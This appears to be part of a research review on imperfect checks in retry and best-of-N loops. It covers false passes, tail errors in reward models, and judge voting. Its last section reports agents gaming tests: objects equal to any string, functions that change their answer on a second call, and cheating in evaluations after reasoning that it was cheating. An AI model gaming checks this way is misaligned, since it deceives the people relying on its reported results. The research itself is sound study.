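| 100 | 56.0% | 43.9% | 0.1% |

More attempts never reduce the number of correct outputs, so a developer who counts only those would keep retrying. But going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 4.6 points of correct outputs and 22.4 points of wrong ones that pass the check. Without the extra attempts, those tasks would have failed visibly, and a person could have taken them over.

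How many attempts to allow therefore depends on how much harm a false pass does. Suppose a correct output is worth 1, a false pass causes a loss of C, and making an attempt doesn't itself affect the payoff. On a single task, the expected payoff is the chance that something passes times a fixed amount, which is positive if precision exceeds C/(1 + C). The developer should retry until something passes if precision is above that threshold, and otherwise not start. Limiting the number of retries makes sense only when tasks differ, and the developer should then stop once a pass on the next attempt would have a precision below C/(1 + C). In the example, that means four attempts if C = 1 and two if C = 4. If C = 8, even a first-attempt pass isn't reliable enough to use.

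How fast the mix shifts depends on how many very hard tasks there are. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for a perfect check, which is that n failures multiply the weight of tasks with success rate p by (1 − p)^n, relative to the original mix. The rule also holds for an imperfect check if τ = 1 and f is the same for every task, since false passes then remove easy and hard tasks at the same rate.

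They also measured, for several models and benchmarks, an exponent α such that the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−α). If success rates follow a beta distribution, the average chance that the next attempt is correct is about α/n after n failures. With a false-pass rate of f, new passes are therefore more often wrong than right after roughly α/f failures. α was 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and 0.12 for a coding agent on real GitHub issues. If f is 5%, that point comes after about seven failures for the Llama model and about two for the coding agent. These rough figures suggest that the decline can begin within the number of retries an ordinary product makes.

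In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about loops that collect training data. They prove that if all values of p are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the first pass is false rises with N, the number of attempts needed to get it. Under their assumptions (again τ = 1 and a constant f), this probability is fN/(1 + fN). With f = 0.05, it is 5% on the first attempt, 33% on the tenth and 50% on the twentieth.

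The result depends heavily on the assumption that f is constant. Suppose every task has p = 0.2, but half have sloppy tests that pass 50% of wrong programs and half have good tests that pass 1%. Then 50% of outputs that pass on the first attempt are correct, compared with 96% of those that first pass on the tenth. This is because most tasks with sloppy tests get a pass within the first few attempts, so nearly all the tasks remaining by the tenth have good tests. Late passes are therefore more likely to be correct when test quality varies, but less likely to be correct because of task difficulty, and arithmetic alone can't establish which effect is stronger in practice.

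A version of the problem also arises within one search, if only new finds count. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a loop that generates candidate discoveries, keeps those that a check accepts and retrains on them. Let M be the chance that a draw is valid and not yet found, and let W be the chance that it is invalid. To keep the wrong share of newly accepted items below w, the false-pass rate must be at most about

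τMw / (W(1 − w)).

Suppose half of all draws are invalid and the loop can tolerate 10% wrong items among those it accepts. If one draw in ten is a new valid find, the check can pass at most 2.2% of invalid draws. If only one draw in a thousand is a new valid find, that limit drops to 0.022%. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap, because the loop's own progress makes new valid finds rarer until a fixed check is inadequate.

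### Evidence that late passes are worse

Rao and colleagues tested their prediction with human graders. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote up to eight answers to each mathematics problem, and a program passed an answer if its final result matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get at least one pass and one failure, and drew 100 passing answers at random from each group. Three people with doctorates in mathematics graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

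| Attempts needed | False passes, human graders | False passes, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | False passes, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

With 100 answers per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could easily be chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% is about three standard errors. The two AI judges each graded 1,000 answers per group and found the same rise, though their percentages were much lower.

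The absolute figures are less reliable than the trend. The AI judges had instructions to fail a correct result if the reasoning didn't support it. If the mathematicians applied a similar standard, many of the false passes were correct results reached by bad reasoning, which matters for training data but less to someone who only wants the number. Each answer also had only one human grader. The first group leaves out problems where the first two answers both passed, so 28% probably overstates how common false passes are on the easiest problems.

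In another experiment, Rao and colleagues replaced the reference answers to 20% of the problems with "0", so a pass on one of these problems is nearly always false. The loop found an answer matching the planted "0" in 4.3% of cases with two attempts and in 28.1% with sixteen. If each pair of attempts had an independent 4.3% chance, eight pairs would give about 30%, so repetition accounts for the increase without any change in how the model answers.

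Hou (2026) varied the quality of the check in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. A one-billion-parameter model answered each of 512 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 32 times. Hou then selected one answer per question using an accurate grader, the same grader with some verdicts flipped at random, or a check of the answer's format alone.

| Check | Accuracy of the selected answer |
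| --- | --- |
| None (one random answer) | 20.9% |
| Accurate grader | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Format only | 21.3% |

Flipping 10% of verdicts makes τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If every question had the average success rate, p = 20.9%, the precision formula would give 70%, but the measured accuracy was 53%. Variation in difficulty explains why the measured accuracy was lower. Precision rises steeply with p, then flattens, so hard questions lower the average more than easy ones raise it. On nearly a quarter of the questions, none of the 32 answers was correct, but the grader with flipped verdicts would almost always have passed at least one.

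The same flips did little harm when Hou used the verdicts to train the model. With 10% of the verdicts flipped, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the gain from an accurate grader, whereas selection kept only 57%. Random mistakes largely cancel in training because it averages over many verdicts, but nothing cancels a mistake about the single answer that selection returns.

In simulations by Meir and colleagues, an imperfect check led to more correct answers than a perfect one when attempts were limited. They replayed a Llama model's recorded answers to GSM8K questions with simulated checks, working on each question until an answer passed before moving on. When the total number of attempts equalled the number of questions, the perfect check led to correct answers on 34% of questions. A check that passed a quarter of wrong answers and failed 5% of correct ones led to 68%, because false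 passes stopped the loop from using all its attempts on a few very hard questions. With enough attempts to finish, the perfect check reached 99% and the imperfect one 90%, with wrong answers marked as correct on the remaining 10%. Meir and colleagues recommend giving every unsolved question one attempt before any question gets another, to avoid that waste without relying on false passes.

### Weak models and strong models

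The concern about retrying with imperfect tests goes back to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). Many people hoped at the time that a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying again until its code passed the tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests from two similar benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the check. They counted a program as correct if it passed a much larger set of hidden tests. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem from each model and at least 50 per MBPP problem.

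Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often than those from stronger models. For several models, precision was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Retrying can't raise a model's accuracy above its precision, so these models can't match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy however many times they retry. A minority of problems with poor tests caused most of the effect.

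Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to false passes and looked for the best number of attempts. It was often below ten, even when computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. They attribute this to a tendency for problems that need more attempts to be harder. The payoff calculation above supports that explanation, since a single task can't produce a best number between zero and infinity. For every model they tested, programs that passed by mistake were also worse than correct programs at following instructions about naming, comments and line length, which no test measured.

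In October 2026, Iyengar reanalysed these data and found that the tests accepted a larger share of wrong programs when the model was stronger. Across 17 models on HumanEval, this false-pass rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Across ten models on MBPP, the correlation was 0.95. This pattern at first seems to contradict the original result, but a smaller share of the stronger models' accepted programs were wrong.

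Both can be true because precision also depends on p. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and has a false-pass rate of 31%, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and has a false-pass rate of 1.5%. (The success rates are invented.) Then 97% of the strong model's passing programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's. A strong model makes few mistakes, but they are probably close to correct and hard to catch with a short list of tests.

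A false-pass rate measured with last year's model may therefore be much too low for this year's. If the check compares a score with a threshold, developers can correct for this by resetting the threshold. Iyengar found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than wrong answers from the smaller one. The difference disappeared after Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of correct answers passed. A fixed test suite has no threshold to reset, so the only way to make it stricter is to write more tests.

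### Software patches that pass their tests

HumanEval problems are short exercises. SWE-bench Verified uses real issues from open-source Python projects, which are closer to what coding agents do at work. An agent writes a patch, and the benchmark counts the issue as resolved if the patch passes tests from the project. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined passing patches and found that the benchmark ran only the test files the developers had changed when fixing the issue. A patch could therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

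The study also introduced PatchDiff, which generates new tests to find inputs on which the agent's patch and the developers' fix behave differently. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of this kind of evidence, reports the results for 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all the developers' tests showed that 68 of the patches (8%) were wrong. PatchDiff flagged 260 (30%), of which 215 had passed all the developers' tests.

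A patch that behaves differently isn't necessarily wrong. People examined 77 of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. If those 77 are typical of all the flagged patches, and every patch that neither method caught is correct, then between 11% and 31% of the passing patches were wrong. The range is wide almost entirely because of the undecided cases. In some, the issue never specified what the program should do on the input in question, and in others the developers' fix had changed a behavior incidentally. V itself is undefined for such patches, since nobody had settled what a correct patch would do.

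These figures describe patches that the three systems submitted, so they don't measure how false passes build up as one agent retries. They do give some idea of how f affects results with realistic tests, since even at the low end about one passing patch in nine was wrong. Mistakes can also come from the code around the tests. The audit reports that another project, UTBoost, changed the verdicts on 79 SWE-bench Verified patches just by fixing the program that reads the test logs.

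### Why more judges may not help

The usual response to an unreliable judge is to take a majority vote of several, which helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If nine judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, a majority accepts only about 10%. If the same 30% fool every judge and the rest fool none, the majority still accepts 30%.

Real AI judges fall between these extremes. A third of the wrong answers to the MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of Iyengar's eight judges. When most judges would accept a wrong answer, voting makes it nearly certain to get through, rather than just likely.

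Whether this lowers precision depends on what voting does to correct answers. Let T_k and F_k be the chances that a majority of k verdicts accepts a correct and a wrong answer. Precision depends on the two rates only through the ratio f/τ, so on a given task a vote of k lowers it exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

In words, voting hurts if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

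Iyengar gives two examples in which 40% of answers are correct. In both, a judge has a 75% chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers and a 5% chance of accepting each of the rest, so a single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote of many judges accepts 60%. In the first example, every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%. Voting doesn't change how many correct answers pass, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. In the second, each correct answer is accepted by 60% of judges, so a large vote accepts all of them and precision rises from 46% to 53%. Voting accepts more wrong answers in both examples, so a higher false-pass rate alone doesn't prove that voting has done harm.

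The measured effects were smaller. On MATH-500, replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but its average across problems hardly changed, and the share of problems with a correct final answer changed by at most 0.3 percentage points.

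The same judges improved results on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A vote of nine cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct answers by 7%. Precision rose on 86% of the questions, and the share answered correctly rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64. The gain grew with the number of candidates because a false pass matters more when the loop has more chances to find one.

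Combining the judges' opinions differently doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Iyengar also pooled many weak judges and reward models into a graded score and kept the top-scoring answer. This method selected a correct answer for 86 to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the voting judges. On GPQA, its accuracy was about 43%, which was worse than asking a single judge once.

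## Whether the errors of real checks have heavy tails

Nearly all the relevant measurements are of reward models, which are easy to run on thousands of answers. Researchers first measured how true quality changed as selection became stronger, then examined the scores themselves, and later checked how often the highest-scoring answers were correct.

### A reward model in place of human judges

Measuring the effect of hard selection takes far more quality judgements than people can supply. Gao and colleagues therefore used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges and treated its score as true quality. They trained proxy reward models of various sizes on its labels, selected outputs with a proxy, and scored those outputs with the gold model. Both V and U are therefore known for every output, and so is the error.

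For best-of-N, they fitted the rise and fall of the gold score with the curve

gain in V = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between selected and ordinary outputs. That divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 1.2 for 10 draws, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000. The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down.

Measuring selection by d makes the curve easy to compare with the normal model. Between 10 and 10,000 draws, the expected maximum of N standard normal draws stays between 1.30 and 1.34 times d. The normal model therefore predicts an almost straight line, and a clearly positive β means that independent normal error alone does not explain the curve.

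The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), then falls slowly as the number of draws grows. If the peak comes at 100 draws, selecting from 10,000 still keeps about three quarters of the peak gain, and the gain doesn't reach zero until about five million draws.

Both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's number of parameters, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score a proxy would reach. Larger language models wrote better outputs and gained less from selection, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller models, and the gold score peaked at about the same divergence. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N both to improve the outputs and to make them worse.

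The gold model is itself a reward model, so any mistake it shares with the proxy counts as quality. The shape of the curve also doesn't identify the cause of the decline, because independent heavy-tailed errors and normal errors that are larger for bad outputs both produce a rise and fall. The formula eventually falls below the starting level, which independent errors can't cause, but the fit may not hold that far out.

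### Sampling the scores

Kwa and colleagues examined the tails directly by plotting the scores that two open reward models gave to large samples of text. One was a small model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha.

Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores for random strings had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and one outlier might have indicated a truly heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give this case less weight because no one would select from random strings.

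They also used an automated search to find strings that Starling scores too highly, since random sampling seldom reaches the extremes. The highest-scoring string got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would almost never generate it. A model that produced this string 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Best-of-N would need about 1.7 million draws to reach that divergence. The search did not find the exploits that their theorem describes, which gain very high scores at a small KL divergence, though a better search might find some.

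These measurements are of scores, but the theorems concern errors. If errors are independent of quality, light-tailed scores rule out heavy-tailed errors, because such errors would produce huge scores often enough to make the scores heavy-tailed too. The same holds without independence if quality stays within fixed bounds, because error and score then never differ by more than a fixed amount.

A check can have light-tailed scores but heavy-tailed errors when quality can be extremely bad and the check fails to detect it. Suppose an AI judge marks an agent's work out of 10 and gives an 8 to a bug fix that also deleted a customer's database. On the judge's scale, the true quality might be minus a million, which would make the error about a million even though no score can exceed 10. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for scores to be light-tailed when both quality and error are heavy-tailed.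 That seems reasonable for reward models, whose scores have no fixed limit, but any check that marks on a fixed scale necessarily has light-tailed scores.

If errors are light-tailed, the decline that Gao and colleagues found needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on quality, so that the outputs a proxy overrated most were bad. They also mention that a stronger search might reveal heavy tails in open reward models, or that the models in the earlier experiments might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

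### Quality by score rank

For best-of-N, the distribution of scores is not quite the right thing to measure anyway, since only the ranking matters. Gui and colleagues instead ask how good outputs are at each rank. Let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at that position. An output at position u wins if the other N − 1 draws all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. The winner's expected quality is therefore

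V(N) = ∫ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. This is an average of quality over all ranks, weighted towards the top. With 8 draws, half of the weight falls on the top 8% of outputs, and with 64 draws, on the top 1%.

So someone who labels one pool of outputs as right or wrong can compute the curve for every N up to the size of the pool, without running best-of-N. For example, suppose five answers to one question are, from lowest score to highest, wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. A random answer is right 40% of the time. If two answers are drawn without replacement, the highest-scoring answer drawn is right 50% of the time. This falls to 40% with three draws, 20% with four and 0% with five, because the top-scoring answer in the pool is wrong and is more likely to be drawn as N grows.

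A related formula gives the value of one more draw:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u).

A new draw changes the outcome only if it outranks every earlier draw. The chance that all N earlier draws rank below u is u^N, and the chance that the new one ranks above u is 1 − u. The product of the two is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of going from 99 draws to 100 depends mainly on whether quality is rising or falling around the top hundredth of the ranking.

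### Sixty-five pairs of task and reward model

Gui and colleagues first tried the method on the simulated checks described earlier. Quality clearly declined within 512 draws in 24 of the 54 main settings and was still rising in 20, while the other 10 were in between. The decline came later and was smaller when score and quality were more strongly correlated. With very heavy-tailed errors (Student-t with 2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 draws to 32 and reduced the drop in quality between the peak and 512 draws from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. With six degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, quality peaked at 128 draws and then dropped by only 0.02 standard deviations. Heavy-tailed errors can therefore lower quality so little that a test on real answers would miss the decline.

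For real checks, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public collection that covers five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, following instructions, and short programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. Each task has about 500 prompts, with 32 answers to each prompt. Four language models from 2024 wrote the answers, and thirteen reward models scored them, which makes 65 pairs of task and reward model. For each pair, Gui and colleagues computed the *tail excess*, which is how much more often the four highest-scoring answers of the 32 are correct than the average answer.

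The tail excess was negative for six pairs, all of them on the programming task.

| Reward model | Right–wrong pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess (points) | Best number of draws | Accuracy lost by 32 draws (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
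| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |

Four of these reward models ranked the wrong program above the right one more than half the time. Selecting with them did harm from the second draw, so they were bad checks from the start rather than good checks that fail at the extreme. A small test on pairs of programs would have revealed this. Only Eurus-7B met the strict standard for a rise followed by a fall, and its accuracy peaked at two draws. None of the 65 pairs, then, is an example of a check that helps substantially at first and then fails, which is the main concern in the second and third views.

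The method can detect failures outside programming. Gui and colleagues included a deliberately crude scorer based on verbosity, and its tail excess was negative on all five tasks.

The top-ranked wrong programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a description of it. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or tests. These correlations don't establish what the reward models responded to.

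The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's tail excess was +13 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −13 points on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of each of the other five reward models in the table also changed sign depending on which model wrote the programs.

### A failure caused by the format

The PPE pools contain only 32 answers per prompt, so Gui and colleagues built larger ones. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and the GSM8K test set. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, none of the eight curves clearly declined.

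In one of the eight answer-only curves, accuracy peaked and then fell. With the reward model Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, accuracy was highest at 4 draws and 6.0 points lower at 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The top 1% of answers by score were correct 3.1 points less often than average, but 5.4 points more often than average when the reward model was also given the question.

Much of the failure on answers shown without their questions may have come from a change of format rather than from the missing question. The answer-only version had also moved the answer into the place meant for the user's message. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note saying that it had been omitted, the loss shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. If the format was the cause, the case is close to the extremal effect, since a check that works on familiar input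 went wrong on an unfamiliar kind. However, the experimenters supplied that input here, whereas in the extremal effect selection finds it.

### Ten thousand answers per problem

Yano and colleagues went much deeper. They used a public dataset with 10,000 answers to each problem, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, for 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. The results for one of their reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, are typical. (The early-stopping columns use the stopping rule described earlier.)

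| Draws | All problems | All, with early stopping | Problems with a decline | The same, with early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 33.5% | 33.5% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| 256 | 36.4% | 36.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 2,048 | 38.7% | 38.3% | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| 8,192 | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% |

Average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 draws, but accuracy collapsed on some problems. Yano and colleagues chose those problems because accuracy declined on them, so the size of the decline doesn't show how common such problems are. With 8,192 draws from a pool of 10,000, the selected answer is also usually one of the few highest-scoring answers in the pool, so the end of each problem's curve depends on whether those few happen to be right.

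In 71% of cases, right answers scored higher on average but wrong answers' scores varied more, which is the condition for accuracy to eventually decline. This seems at odds with the steady rise in average accuracy. Part of the explanation may be that variance counts unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail on the low side for all six reward models. Wrong answers varied more partly because some had very low scores, which selection would not pick.

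Yano and colleagues also tested which standard distributions fit the scores, using answers to MATH problems from the language model Pythia-12B. For wrong answers scored by the Skywork model in the table, a normal distribution passed the test of fit on 9% of problems, and the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution did no better. A lopsided version of the normal distribution passed on 41%, and adding heavy tails to it lowered this to 34%. The scores are therefore not normal, but lopsidedness explains the difference better than heavy tails do. This kind of test mostly reflects the bulk of the distribution and could easily miss a rare glitch.

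### Estimating tails without labels

A deployed system rarely knows which answers are correct, so a way to detect trouble from the scores alone would be useful. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule is designed to do this, but its assumption that right answers score higher on average was wrong in 11% of cases. The mistake usually does no extra harm, because the rule stops early only if the lower-scoring group varies more. It does harm when the right answers score lower on average and vary more, because stopping then prevents a late recovery. This happened in 1.4% of cases. Also requiring the two means to differ by at least one point reduces that share to 0.4%, but it reduces the share of cases in which stopping could help from 71% to 57%.

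The rule mainly saves computation. With the reward model in the table and a limit of 8,192 draws, it used 28% fewer draws and had almost the same overall accuracy. On the problems with a decline, it prevented about a third of the loss.

A different approach comes from Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*. Their method adjusts how boldly to select for each prompt. It scales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, sorts them from the highest, r₁, downwards, and takes the top K, where K is about √N. It then computes a version of the Hill estimator, a standard statistic for tails:

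κ = (1/K) Σ ln((1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_i)), summed over the top K scores.

When κ is small, the method weights answers almost exponentially by score, which is close to plain best-of-N. As κ grows, it moves towards the cautious linear weighting of InferenceTimePessimism.

Hsu and colleagues use "heavy tail" in a different sense from the theorems. Their scores can't exceed 1, and they call the tail heavy when κ, which describes how densely answers cluster near that maximum, is large. In their model, the chance that an answer scores in the top tenth of the scale is 0.1^(1/κ), which is 79% when κ is 10, 10% when κ is 1, and one in ten billion when κ is 0.1.

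Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with three small language models and four reward models, using up to 1,024 draws. Accuracy typically rose and then declined with plain best-of-N, and levelled off early with InferenceTimePessimism. *Best-of-Tails* reached higher accuracy than InferenceTimePessimism without the decline. In the other two studies, mathematics scores held up well. The reward models may explain the difference, since Yano and colleagues chose theirs from the top of a recent ranking, while Hsu and colleagues included older and smaller ones. Nobody has yet run both sets of reward models on the same answers.

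κ depends only on the scores, so it can be large whether the answers near the maximum are good or bad. If a reward model recognises correct answers well and gives them all nearly full marks, κ is large and the method becomes cautious even though selecting more aggressively would be safe. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be misleading when the scores have several peaks, and that it is noisy below about 50 draws, when it rests on seven scores or fewer. Gui and colleagues found that the spread of the top scores did not help predict which pairs in their data needed a limit on N. They could not test *Best-of-Tails* itself, because the PPE scores lack the fixed maximum it requires.

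### What a finite pool cannot show

Suppose a check is sound except that every output in the top fraction δ of its ranking is wrong. The defect affects best-of-N only if at least one draw lands in that fraction, which has probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. If δ is one in a thousand, the defect can lower accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points with 4 draws, 3 with 32, 23 with 256, and 63 with 1,000. Gui and colleagues use this bound to show that a defect stays nearly invisible until N is about 1/δ.

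A developer who tests with pools of 32 therefore learns very little about what would happen with 1,000 draws. Labelling more prompts doesn't help much, because it only makes the estimate of the curve up to 32 more precise. The developer needs more answers per prompt, and even those can't rule out a rarer defect.

Gui and colleagues suggest extrapolating instead, by plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. A line that bends down ever more steeply suggests normal-like errors, a straight line suggests the exponential case, and a line that flattens suggests heavy tails. They did not try this on PPE, where 32 answers per prompt are too few. Extrapolation also assumes that the highest scores arise in the same way as the ones just below them, which is false if a glitch produces the highest scores.

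The limit matters a great deal for a search over a million candidates, but less for a choice among a few. The coding agent Codex makes at most four attempts under its best-of-N setting, which is well within the range that these studies cover, though its kind of check differs from theirs.

### Limits on the number of draws

If quality declines within the tested range, the simplest remedy is to stop drawing where quality peaks. Gui and colleagues tried this on PPE by splitting the prompts for each pair into two halves. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the best limit for that half, from 1 to 32 draws, and measured the result on the other. Otherwise they left N at 32. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 trials.

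The limit clearly helped in nine trials, eight on programming and one on science questions. Compared with always using 32 draws, it raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points across all 65 pairs and 9.2 points across the six pairs in the table above. A softer rule, which considers all 32 answers but doesn't always take the top one, did about as well, with gains of 0.68 and 9.2 points.

Tail excess was a good predictor of which trials would benefit from the limit. Given one trial where the limit clearly helped and one where it didn't, tail excess ranked the two correctly 98% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy, which gives the top ranks no special weight, did so 97% of the time, and the difference could be chance. For these reward models, then, the standard test of a check would have caught nearly all the problems, and the extra information from the top ranks was mainly useful for choosing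 the limit.

For four of the six reward models, the best limit was a single draw, which means not using the check at all. A limit chosen this way also applies only to the language model that wrote the answers, as the reversals between Llama and Claude programs show, so a developer who upgrades the model has to label a new pool of answers.

### Checks that these studies did not cover

All these measurements concern reward models that score fairly short texts, mostly answers that are either right or wrong. None of the studies measured the top of the ranking for AI judges that review long agent tasks, such as a day's work on a codebase, or for human graders who choose among many proposals. Quality is less likely to have a floor in those settings, because an agent can do far more damage than a wrong answer to a math problem.

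Collecting a pool of data as large as the one for MATH-500, which has 256 attempts at each of 500 tasks, would require 128,000 attempts. If each took an hour, that would be more than 14 years of agent time. Someone would then have to establish the true quality of each result without relying on the judge under test.

When a judge marks on a short scale and many attempts tie for the top score, the tail of the error distribution hardly matters. If twenty attempts out of a hundred all get 10 out of 10, best-of-N has to choose among them at random. The judge then works like a pass-or-fail check with a pass mark of 10, so the figure to measure is its precision.

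## Whether gaming a check requires intent

The calculations in the previous sections use only how often a model produces each kind of output and which kinds the check accepts. The results are the same whether or not the model knows about the check or is trying to pass it, which suggests that gaming doesn't require intent. Yet many AI agents in recent experiments read the tests and then wrote code to get around them, which looks much more like cheating than luck.

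### Selection without knowledge of the check

Suppose every list in the invoice test suite is either already sorted or has one pair of neighbours the wrong way round. A function that makes a single pass, swapping neighbours where necessary, sorts all of these lists but fails on most lists that a customer would supply. An unfinished sorting loop is an ordinary bug, so a model that has never seen the suite will write one now and then, and a system that retries until the tests pass will sometimes return it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that picking an algorithm by its results on test inputs affects only which algorithm people use, not how it performs.

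Selection can also exploit flaws in ways that look deliberate. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to land a simulated aircraft. Such an algorithm repeatedly varies candidate solutions at random and keeps the best scorers. It found a force so large that its value overflowed to zero in the simulator, which earned a perfect score. Random variation involves no intent, but because the algorithm builds on its best earlier candidates, it can reach flaws that independent draws would almost never hit.

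A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and varies only N. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with models that control robots. A check predicts the reward of each proposed action, and the robot carries out the action with the highest prediction. In one task, placing a frying pan, going from 5 proposals to 75 raised the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, but their reward without the check's errors fell from 0.0036 to −0.0014. In another task, handing over a soda, the robot succeeded 50% of the time with 5 proposals and 10% with 75.

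The researchers picked these tasks because they show the effect strongly, so the numbers don't measure how common it is. With a perfect check, drawing more proposals raised the rate of safe completion across all 60 cases from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut safety violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. The perfect check did not make the robot model more honest, so the declines under a flawed check must come from the check.

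### Agents that can see the tests

Zhong and colleagues took tasks from coding benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions, so any program that passes the tests violates the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in a set based on SWE-bench Verified, but only 2.9% in a similar set of short programming problems.

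Some of the passing programs were elaborate. GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects are equal to any string, so that a test could compare one with two different strings and succeed both times. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer on the second. A model without access to the tests would almost never write such code by accident, so drawing many samples can't explain these programs. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero.

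*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time without being prompted to. In some runs, the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then did it anyway. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, and Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

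When an agent edits a test file to pass a check, its behavior is closer to the adversarial Goodhart effect, though the fit isn't perfect. An adversary has other aims, whereas the agent may have no goal beyond passing. In that case the causal effect describes the behavior at least as well, since the agent raises the score without improving the quality of its work.

Breaking a rule doesn't establish intent either. The models AISI tested often wrote no reasoning about the step that broke the rule, and when asked afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI says its use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent. NIST, the US standards agency, defines one type of cheating, "solution contamination", by the information an agent uses, not its motive. Zhong and colleagues describe a case where Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code to match an altered test and justified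 it as backward compatibility. They couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

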